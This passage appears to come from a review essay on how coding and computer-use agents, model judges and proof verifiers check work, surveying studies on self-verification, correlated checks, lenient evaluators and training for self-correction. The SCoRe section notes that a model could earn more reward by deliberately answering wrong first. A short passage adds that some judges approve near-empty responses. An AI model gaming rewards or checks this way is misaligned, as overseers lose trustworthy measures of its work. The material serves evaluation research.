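The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors than the weaker ones. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong models make errors that are harder to detect, and suggests that running commands does not remove the problem. The stronger models still reached much higher final accuracy, because they started with more correct candidates and repaired most of the errors they found. Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. That doesn't show that better repair alone would raise accuracy, since models that are good at solving tasks tend to be good at fixing errors too.

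Multiplying the published rates for each model suggests that repairs of detected errors account for about 18 or 19 of the 25 points, and for about 19 of GPT-5.5's 29 points. Some of the remainder probably comes from agents that found no errors in the first round of checks but changed the candidate anyway. The 51.52% therefore applies to a pass on the first candidate, and the chance that the agent's final solution is right is higher.

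The study counts the earliest complete attempt as the first candidate, even if the agent treated it as a draft, so some of the 25 points come from ordinary debugging. It also counts a check as a pass even if the agent only confirmed that the required file existed. The figure for thorough tests is presumably higher than 52%, but Luo and colleagues do not separate them from narrow checks.

The classifications also contain errors. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three models that read the records were right between 77% and 87% of the time. All three agreed on the exact position of the first candidate in about three quarters of runs. Luo and colleagues later used their findings to design a training method for self-verification.

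### What a pass is worth

Agents pass 90% of their correct candidates and catch 61% of their wrong ones, but only half of the candidates they pass are correct, because most of the first candidates were wrong.

Suppose an agent checks 100 candidates, of which 31 are right, close to the average in the study. It passes 90% of the right ones (28) and catches 61% of the 69 wrong ones (42), passing the other 27. Of the 55 candidates it passes, 28 are right. Now suppose an agent that gets 80 of 100 candidates right at first applies the same checks.

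| | 31 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right candidates that pass | 28 | 72 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 27 | 8 |
| Share of passes that are right | 51% | 90% |
| Wrong candidates flagged | 42 | 12 |
| Right candidates flagged | 3 | 8 |
| Share of error reports that are right | 93% | 60% |

This is an illustration, not a result from the study. It assumes that every check ends in either a pass or an error report, and the published rates are averages across models.

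The same calculation works for any starting accuracy. If *a* is the share of candidates that are right, *c* the share of right candidates that pass, and *d* the share of wrong candidates that the check detects, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{c}{1-d}$$

With *c* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.61, the last factor is 0.90/0.39, or about 2.3, so a pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is right by 2.3. If a developer expects an agent to succeed four times in five, a pass raises the odds from 4 to 9.2, which strongly supports accepting the work. If the agent usually fails, a pass brings the odds only to about even.

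Error reports, by contrast, become less reliable as more candidates are right. They are nearly always correct when most candidates are wrong, but if 80 candidates were right, four in ten reports would be false alarms. The drop is smaller in the real data, from 99% correct for Qwen3.5-9B to 87% for GPT-5.5. As agents improve, developers may need to worry less about errors that a check misses and more about good work that an agent changes because of a mistaken error report.

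The rates will change as accuracy rises. If a stronger agent detects only half of its errors, as GPT-5.5 did, the factor falls from 2.3 to 1.8. With 80 right candidates, 88% of the candidates that pass would be right instead of 90%, so the starting accuracy matters much more here than the drop in detection.

### Do an agent's own tests help?

Coding agents often write new tests while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 runs to see whether these tests help. Six models attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in a harness that suggested testing edge cases but left the method to the model.

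The models differed greatly in how often they wrote test files, and the ones that wrote more did not consistently solve more problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them on 83.6% of problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them on only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When agents wrote tests, they ran them more often on problems they failed to solve (6.5 times on average, compared with 4.8 on problems they solved), probably because harder problems need more work.

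In these files, the agents mostly wrote lines that print a value for the model to look at. A normal test contains an assertion, a line that states the expected result and fails if the program gives a different one. On problems it solved, Claude's test files had an average of 20 prints and 5 assertions. A print can reveal something the model did not know, but the program reports no failure, so the model has to recognise a wrong value itself. The models that looked at database rows in 2023 were in a similar position.

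Comparing different models can't show what the tests contribute, because the models also differ in ability. The researchers therefore changed the instructions. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any.

| | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
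| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved was statistically significant, but that does not prove that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of 6 points would matter to most developers. Each model attempted each problem only once under each instruction, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so the results of a single run depend a good deal on chance.

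These results are compatible with the 25-point improvement in the command-line study because the two measure different things. Luo and colleagues counted any check, including compiling a program or inspecting a file, while Chen, Peng and colleagues counted only new test files. Agents that wrote no new test files, including those told not to, could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. The second study therefore shows that requiring new test files may add work without much benefit, but it does not measure what would happen if agents could not run anything.

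The effect may be small partly because many tests are wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of tests for a bug as correct if it reproduces the bug in the original code and passes once the reference fix is in place, while the tests of existing behaviour pass throughout. When models wrote tests directly, an average of only 13% met this standard. A method that first worked out the requirements raised the figure to between 23% and 46%. A test with the wrong expectation can lead an agent to damage a correct fix. But the paper reports that imperfect tests can still improve the final result, perhaps because an agent can learn something about the program by running them.

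### Checkers that reject good work

An agent that tests its own edit has to judge only one solution. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder job of writing a program that would accept any valid solution to a task and reject any invalid one. The agents never saw the solutions used to test their programs. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions, about a third of them valid. The valid solutions include unusual but permitted approaches, and the invalid ones include partial work, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

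All 19 models' checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted). GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 95% of invalid solutions and accepting 67% of valid ones. On average, models accepted 79% of valid solutions when they only had to check which functions an agent had called, but only 40% for changes to software and 28% for tasks that alter records, such as bookings or bank accounts.

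The high rejection rates are less impressive than they look, because many checkers rejected every solution. In the records analysed for nine models, such checkers produced 88% to 96% of all wrongful rejections. In a separate set of runs by GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the checkers rejected every solution, so most of its errors came from checkers that did not work at all for their task rather than from slightly harsh judgement across all of them.

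In one banking task, an agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations, but left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. The bank's rules allowed the lookup, and all nine valid solutions included it, so the checker rejected all nine. In a retail task, a checker identified office items from a list of keywords that did not include headphones, and it also rejected every valid solution.

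The agents had tested their checkers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers written by GPT-6 Astra to see why this testing had not exposed the faults. In eight cases, the agent tested the checker only on solutions that fitted its mistaken assumption. For example, a checker for a bug in Django, a web framework, wrongly restricted which files a solution could change, and the agent's sample solution changed only a permitted file. More tests of this kind would also have passed. In the other eight cases, no sample solution meant to be valid had ever passed, but the agent submitted the checker anyway.

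A limit of 20 test runs per task caused part of the trouble. At the higher reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used up the limit on 77 of 127 tasks in one harness and 98 in another, often before it had written the checker. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall score. The researchers chose the 16 cases to explain known failures, so the cases do not show how common each cause is.

### Too lenient and too strict

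Agents in the command-line study passed 39% of their wrong first candidates and flagged about 10% of the right ones as wrong. In VerifierBench, the models' checkers passed at most 21% of wrong solutions but rejected at least 30% of right ones. Agents could run code in both studies, which tested some of the same models.

A likely explanation is that the agent confuses its own solution with what the task requires, which can cause either error depending on whose work it is checking. Suppose an agent believes that a missing password always arrives as an empty one, and that the fix belongs in the login function. When it tests its own edit, it sends an empty password and the edit passes, because neither the edit nor the test accounts for a missing password that arrives in another form. Now suppose the agent writes a checker for other people's fixes, and the checker requires a change to the login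 function. It will reject a colleague's correct fix if that fix is in the code that reads incoming requests.

The two settings also differ in other ways. An agent working at the command line can notice that a failure came from a faulty test and fix the test, but a submitted checker has to run as written. Some checkers also return a failure when they hit an internal error, which counts as a rejection. VerifierBench includes unfinished and untouched solutions, which are easier to reject than an agent's sincere attempt. No one has run the same checks on both an agent's own work and other valid solutions, so the explanation remains untested.

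Which error matters more depends on how the harness uses the verdict. If a pass ends the run, a lenient check lets bugs through. If the checks select examples for training a model, an overly strict one discards good solutions, especially unusual ones. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a checker for both errors by changing something the task leaves open and confirming that the solution still passes, then breaking a single requirement and confirming that it fails. They have not measured how much this helps. For a bug fix, the second test is easy to set up because the original code should fail. The first is harder because it needs a correct solution that the agent would not have written, and a separate reviewing agent may or may not supply one.

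Official evaluators can be wrong too. Before building their benchmark, Yin and colleagues audited the evaluators of 267 existing tasks and dropped 45, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. They dropped 35 of those 37 because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Luo and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it is unclear whether that version has the same fault. If it does, some of the candidates they counted as right were wrong, and a pass from an agent's own checks would be even weaker evidence of a right answer than their figures suggest.

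## Do more checks or a separate evaluator help?

When a coding agent approves its own faulty fix, a developer can have the model check the fix several more times. Another option is an evaluator, a separate model call or agent that judges another call's output. Both are easy to add to a harness, but how much they help depends mainly on whether the checks miss the same errors.

### If checks err independently

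In the example based on the command-line agents, a check passed 90% of right candidates and 39% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a candidate was right by about 2.3. Suppose a harness accepts a candidate only after it passes *k* checks of this quality, and each check errs independently of the others. Every pass then multiplies the odds by 2.3 again. With *a*, *c* and *d* as before (the share of candidates that are right, the share of right ones that pass, and the share of wrong ones that a check detects),

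$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid k\text{ passes})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid k\text{ passes})} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\left(\frac{c}{1-d}\right)^{k}$$

Passing five checks would multiply the odds that a candidate is right by about 65. If 31 of 100 candidates were right before checking, about 97% of the accepted ones would be right. Each check adds the same amount of evidence on a logarithmic scale, and the share of accepted candidates that are wrong falls exponentially as checks are added. The harness would also reject some right candidates, because each has only a 59% chance of passing all five checks.

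Independence is a strong assumption, because it means a second check is just as likely to catch an error the first check missed as one that no check has seen. The assumption fails for the faulty login edit. If a model believes that a missing password always arrives as an empty one, it will probably approve the edit on the fifth reading for the same reason as on the first.

### The errors that survive

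*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) drops this assumption and gives each wrong answer its own chance of passing a check. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong fixes each have a 10% chance of passing and the other 50 have a 50% chance. The first check passes about 30 of them, 5 from the first group and 25 from the second. A second check passes about 13 of those 30, nearly all from the second group. If errors were independent, it would pass 30% again, leaving only 9. The second check catches a smaller share because the first has already removed mostly the errors that are easy to catch.

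Let *p*₀ be the share of answers that are right at the start and *m*ₖ the average, over all wrong answers, of the chance of fooling the checker raised to the power *k*. If right answers always pass, the share of accepted answers that are right after *k* checks is

$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,m_k}$$

If every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, this gives the same result as independent checks. With two or more checks, any variation in that chance makes *m*ₖ larger and the accepted answers less reliable.

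In Han's worked example, half the answers are right, a wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing a check on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The verdicts would be independent at a correlation of 0, and the checker would always repeat its first verdict at 1.

| Checks passed | Accepted answers right, if checks are independent | Accepted answers right, with correlation 0.3 |
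|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check passes 30% of the wrong answers. The second passes 51% of those that remain, and the fifth passes 74%. The share of wrong answers that pass all five checks, *m*₅, is 0.049, so the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049) = 0.953. A developer who assumed independence would expect about one accepted answer in 400 to be wrong, but about one in 21 is. When there are already many checks, doubling their number still leaves about a third of the failures.

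Some errors may pass every check. If 10% of wrong answers always pass the checker, *m*ₖ can never fall below 0.1. When half the answers are right to begin with, reliability cannot exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, however many checks the harness runs. If 80% are right, the limit is 97.6%. But Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger model's errors are often harder to see, so the share that always passes may grow as the model improves.

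A developer can estimate the correlation by collecting the model's own wrong answers and asking for two verdicts on each. Han advises adding checks if the correlation is low and spending the money on a different kind of check, such as another model family or a tool, if it is high. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In one simulation, 10% of errors always passed, which put the ceiling at 91%. In another, 10% of errors passed 97% of the time, and there was no ceiling below 100%. The two simulations produced nearly identical data with five verdicts per error, but they were distinguishable with 50 verdicts per error.

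Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, not a measurement of any model. Han cites Tsui's blind-spot measurements as evidence that shared errors are common, but they can't be used to estimate the correlation either, because they mostly concern inserted errors.

### When another check makes things worse

The formula above assumes that right answers always pass. Han then lets the chance of passing vary among right answers too. In the second worked case, a right answer passes a check 67% of the time on average, and wrong answers behave as before. For 1,000 answers, half of them right, Han's figures work out as follows:

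| Checks passed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 79% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62% |

Reliability peaks at five checks and then falls. The wrong answers that remain by then are the hardest to detect, and the sixth check passes 78% of them but only 76% of the remaining right answers. Here, right answers that pass nearly every time are rarer than wrong answers that do, so a long series of checks eventually removes right answers faster. If the checks had been independent, with the same average pass rates, reliability would have reached 98% after five checks and kept rising.

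When a harness can keep generating new candidates until one passes, and each attempt is a fresh draw, rejecting more of the right candidates makes it more likely that the accepted one is wrong. This follows from Han's own formula, although Han suggests that false rejections only add time in this setting.

Some evidence suggests that the chance of passing varies this much among right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors made by automatic checkers. In one of those studies, a model wrongly rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Repeated checks by that model would discard many of an agent's right answers to the hardest problems.

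### Nine judges, two votes

A panel of models from different companies should make more varied mistakes than one model that checks repeatedly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how varied those mistakes are. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human readers counted as the right answer.

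Kohli calculated how often each pair of judges erred on the same items. The effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

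The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even after allowing for some items being harder. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors.

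The comparison slightly favors the best judge over the panel, because Kohli identified that judge from the same results. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might have chosen worse. The questions are also partly matters of interpretation. On items that every judge got wrong, over half the errors came from judges seeing a contradiction where most people did not, and the judges may share a way of reading the instructions that differs from people's. Still, the effective number was also 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

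Kohli's correlation can't be used directly in Han's formula, because it covers both kinds of error, while Han's covers only verdicts on wrong answers. A majority vote also differs from a rule that every judge must approve. But Kohli's result makes it doubtful that using models from several companies is enough to give a developer independent checks.

### Evaluators that accept too much

Shared errors do the most damage when the judges all tend to approve answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges do tend to accept. In one study they cite, a language model that checked answers to competition maths problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A program that compared answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong ones but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, an error such programs usually make when an answer has an unexpected format. One exception among the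 models is AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised maths model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

Some judges approve text with no content. Gupta and Joshi report that responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents. It collected 1,019 records of agents operating web browsers, Windows and Linux desktops and Android phones, in runs of up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 43% of the runs had succeeded. Then 27 models judged the same runs from the agent's thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots, but they had no tools and couldn't inspect the computer.

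A harder subset contained 284 runs, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. Of these 284 runs, 70% were failures. The table shows five of the judges.

| % | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8 | 95.7 | 81.8 | 59.5 | 50.0 |
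| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 31.4 | 2.5 |

Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting a task the agent had left incomplete. On the hard runs, the best judge was no more accurate than a rule that rejected everything, but the judge was still far more useful because the rule would accept no successes.

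Sun and colleagues traced the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's written thoughts and actions. Removing this text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots a judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. A judge that depends on the agent's account of the run will tend to accept a failure when the account ends by claiming success. Developers can't solve this by hiding the account, because the judges did worse without it. Sun and colleagues suggest telling the judge to verify completion explicitly, but they didn't test this. The bug-finding prompts tried on coding agents are a reason for caution, since they lowered confidence in good patches as well as bad ones.

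Running the judges differently helped little. More thinking improved the weakest judge by a few points and the strongest by almost nothing. Running the same judge again, with some randomness in its word choice, changed only 6–9% of its verdicts. If a judge with 85% accuracy made independent errors on each run, about 26% of its verdicts would change, so a second run mostly repeats the first run's mistakes. A majority vote among the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, but cost several times as much. Claude Opus 4.8 alone cost about $100 for the full set, or ten cents a verdict.

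At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a harness could nearly always get the correct verdict if it could select the right judge. But a judge that accepted everything and a judge that rejected everything would together score 100% by this measure, so a high score is weak evidence of the judges' skill.

Agreement among judges is more useful when the harness can leave some cases undecided. To build a training set, Sun and colleagues kept only the runs on which strong judges nearly all agreed, about 85% of the total. An agent could similarly send disputed work to a person, although failures that all the judges miss would still get through.

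### Proofs that must pass five times

Models have had the best results checking their own work on mathematical proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had each model solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and verify its own solutions. The models had no tools, web access or answer key.

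The solver writes a proof and then gets a second turn to review and improve it. In a separate call, a different prompt tells the model to act as an Olympiad grader. This verifier must go through the proof step by step, justify its verdict on each step, and list every problem without trying to fix any. It sorts the problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps, where a claim may be true but needs more support. An optional further call removes false alarms from the list. The solver then revises the proof, and the verifier checks it again.

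The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up on a proof if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, and it can then restart the procedure. The solver revises a proof after an objection, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily lead the harness to discard a good proof. If the solver disagrees with an objection, it is instructed to clarify the passage. This makes the loop less vulnerable to false rejections than Han's series of checks, where a single rejection is final.

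With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems (83%). For comparison, Huang and Yang cite results from MathArena, where people grade models on new contests. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and chose the most promising one for grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. These scores aren't multiples of one sixth, so they must include partial credit or average several runs, while the pipeline's result counts whole problems. This difference in scoring is much too small to explain a gap of more than 45 points.

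Six problems are a small sample, and Epoch AI argued that the spread of difficulty in that year's contest limited what the results could show. All three models failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest. In early experiments, Huang and Yang also gave Gemini a general hint for each of the first two problems, though it later solved both without hints by using more computation. A large gain in a different contest supports the result. MathArena ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. Among the 434 human contestants, these scores would have ranked third and 92nd.

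Huang and Yang report from experience, without measuring error rates, that the verifier seldom misses a critical error, that a few more runs will very likely catch one it has missed, and that it sometimes objects to nearly trivial steps. If more runs do catch the critical errors that one run misses, the correlation between checks is low for such errors. Nobody tested this on proofs that had already passed several times, which are the most likely to contain errors that the verifier always misses.

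### Aletheia's accepted proofs

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on the same pattern for research mathematics. A generator built on Gemini Deep Think, Google's version of Gemini for long reasoning, writes a candidate proof, and a verifier reads it. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes three possible verdicts. If the proof is correct, Aletheia outputs it. If it needs minor fixes, a reviser changes it and returns it to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The agent can also report that it found no solution, and it can search the web to check the literature.

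In February 2026, two versions of Aletheia, running on different Gemini models, attempted FirstProof, ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, added a final check in which Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each proof as a journal referee would and marked it correct, wrong or fixable. Both versions ended with proofs for the same six problems and none for the other four. At least two academic mathematicians then assessed the proofs for each problem.

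| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 5 | Right | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Right |
| 8 | Inadequate | Right, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Right | Right |
| 10 | Right | Right |

Each of the six problems has at least one right proof, which gave Google its headline result of six out of ten. But choosing the better proof for each problem took human expertise. Of the 12 proofs that passed all the checks, 9 were right. If the agents had submitted a wrong proof wherever they submitted nothing, only 9 of 20 proofs would have been right. The option to give up therefore made the output more trustworthy, but a mathematician would still have had to read every accepted proof closely.

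Problem 7 shows what can go wrong with both kinds of error. Aletheia used about ten times as much computing on it as on any earlier problem, partly because the proofs needed more rounds to satisfy the verifier. More rounds also give a flawed proof more chances to pass. Version A's proof used a divisibility rule without establishing the extra conditions the rule requires. The final check marked the proof as fixable, but the proof still had a fatal flaw after the model revised it.

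Version B's proof of the same problem was valid, but a stricter evaluator failed to validate it in three runs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes this evaluator, an agent that examines a proof one step at a time. When the agent also received a missing assumption and a sketch of the official solution, it still marked a step as flawed at first, because a source it found online stated a formula in a different form. It then withdrew the objection as a false alarm. The paper attributes many such failures to conventions that mathematicians leave unstated.

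Later designs keep the loop but divide the checking further. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent points out possible errors and another decides whether they are real. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), two newer systems, Danus and Ansatz, have a language model review intermediate claims before storing them for later use. If a false claim passes that review, later proofs may build on it.

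A proof written in a formal language such as Lean avoids this difficulty, because a program can check every step. The model's judgement still matters because, as Gupta and Joshi note, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### What produces the gain?

The proof-writing loops change several things at once. The verifier starts with a fresh context and a different prompt, and the system uses more computation than a single attempt. Some harnesses also use a different model.

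The evaluator doesn't have to be a different model, since Huang and Yang got large gains with one model in both roles. They suggest that mixing models would catch more errors, and Han's theory predicts that a less correlated check raises the ceiling. But results from Kohli and from Sun and colleagues suggest that a model from another company may be less different than it seems.

A fresh context is unlikely to be enough to prevent lenient judgments. The judges in *OSReward* were lenient even though they had not carried out the runs they judged, and so were the fresh agents that read finished patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The kind of work probably matters. A written proof contains nearly everything a verifier needs to judge it, so a step that doesn't follow is visible in the text. But a judge reading the record of a computer-use run may have no way to confirm, for example,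 that a file was saved. An evaluator that can operate the finished program, like the one in Anthropic's planner and evaluator harness, avoids this problem by collecting its own evidence.

Much of the benefit may come from the verifier's prompt. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules and the step-by-step procedure from a critique prompt for planning puzzles, nearly all the benefit of the critique disappeared. Huang and Yang's prompt also requires a verdict on every step, but they did not try a plainer one.

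More computation almost certainly explains part of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in one call. Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first attempt, and that this was too few for a typical Olympiad problem. They describe the second turn as another thinking budget, and they saw clear improvement from it before the verifier had read anything. The 32 attempts in MathArena's comparison also used a lot of computation, but each started from scratch. The pipeline let the model continue where it had stopped, so the pipeline's advantage may come as much from longer continuous work as from the verdicts.

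Luong and Mirrokni come closer to a fair comparison. They plot Deep Think's scores as it receives more computation, alongside Aletheia's score. On a set of Olympiad-level proofs, Deep Think alone reached about 90%, and Aletheia scored just above that with less computation, so the main benefit of Aletheia's loop there was saving computation. On exercises at the level of a doctoral student, Deep Think reached about 38% and Aletheia about 46%. Aletheia could also search the literature on these harder exercises, which may explain part of its eight-point lead.

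## Can models learn to check themselves?

Huang and Yang's Olympiad loops used only prompts, so they were limited to the checking skill the models already had. Developers can also train a model to check its work, either by giving it examples to copy or by rewarding it when it checks well.

### Why copying corrections fails

An obvious method is to collect transcripts in which a model corrects a wrong answer, then train the model to reproduce them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried two versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths. In the first, the model answered each problem twice, and the researchers kept the transcripts in which the second answer fixed the first. In the second, they paired the model's wrong answers with right ones. They then tested the trained models on 500 new problems, asking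 them to fix any error without telling them whether there was one.

| % of all problems | First answer right | Repaired | Broken | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Copying successful corrections | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 |
| Copying wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
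| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

Every transcript in the first set contained a correction, and the model that learned from them changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer was left alone mostly stopped this, but the model also corrected fewer wrong answers. With right–right pairs, where both the first and revised answers were right, revision no longer changed any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

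Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", meaning that the model learns to give a good first answer and then barely edit it. They also found distribution shift: the transcripts contain the old model's mistakes, but the model makes different ones after training. As training on the wrong–right pairs went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. On programming tasks, training on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

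### Rewarding progress between attempts

Kumar and colleagues instead propose SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The mistakes in training are always ones the model currently makes, which addresses distribution shift but not collapse. When the researchers rewarded only correct second answers, both the first and second answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen. On the training problems, a model that gives its best answer first and repeats it can receive as much reward as one that has learned to correct itself.

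SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can gain little by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it. In the second stage both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, preferably above 1. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and repeating an answer adds no bonus. Taken literally, this gives a reward of 1 + α for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 2 for two right answers, so with α above 1 a model could get more reward by deliberately answering wrong first. There is no sign that this happened, since the first answer was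 right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

Before SCoRe training, a second look lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between these figures, and 14.4 points of it come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that the model corrected rose more modestly, from about 10% to 14.5%. Without the first stage of training, the second look added only 2.2 points, and without the bonus it added 2.6. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the model had not trained on, the second look added 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before training.

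Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts, which many reflection studies don't do. Both methods produced 32 answers per problem. Voting among 32 fresh answers added 7.4 points, while generating 16 fresh answers, revising each once and then voting added 10.5. The models date from early 2024, and the researchers trained only one round of revision.

### Rewarding the verdict

SCoRe rewards better answers but doesn't score the model's verdict on its first answer. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models alternate between solving a problem and verifying the answer, stopping when the verdict was "correct". They first trained the models on between 3,000 and 5,000 transcripts built around the models' own failed attempts. The models learned to imitate the verdicts and the final right answer but not the failed attempts, so they learned to judge mistakes without practising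 them.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which had two versions. One gave +1 or −1 for the last answer only. The other scored every step, including each verdict, which earned +1 if it agreed with the answer key and −1 if it did not. Scoring every step raised the accuracy of the verdicts more, but models trained on the last answer alone usually solved slightly more problems.

On MATH500, a set of the same kind of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the copying stage and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. The starting model had no instruction training, and copying an equal number of ordinary long solutions from a reasoning model raised its score to 80.2%, so most of the gain probably came from learning to write out long solutions. Llama-3.1-8B, which already had instruction training, rose from 48.0% to only 49.6% after copying, then to 55.0% after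 reinforcement learning.

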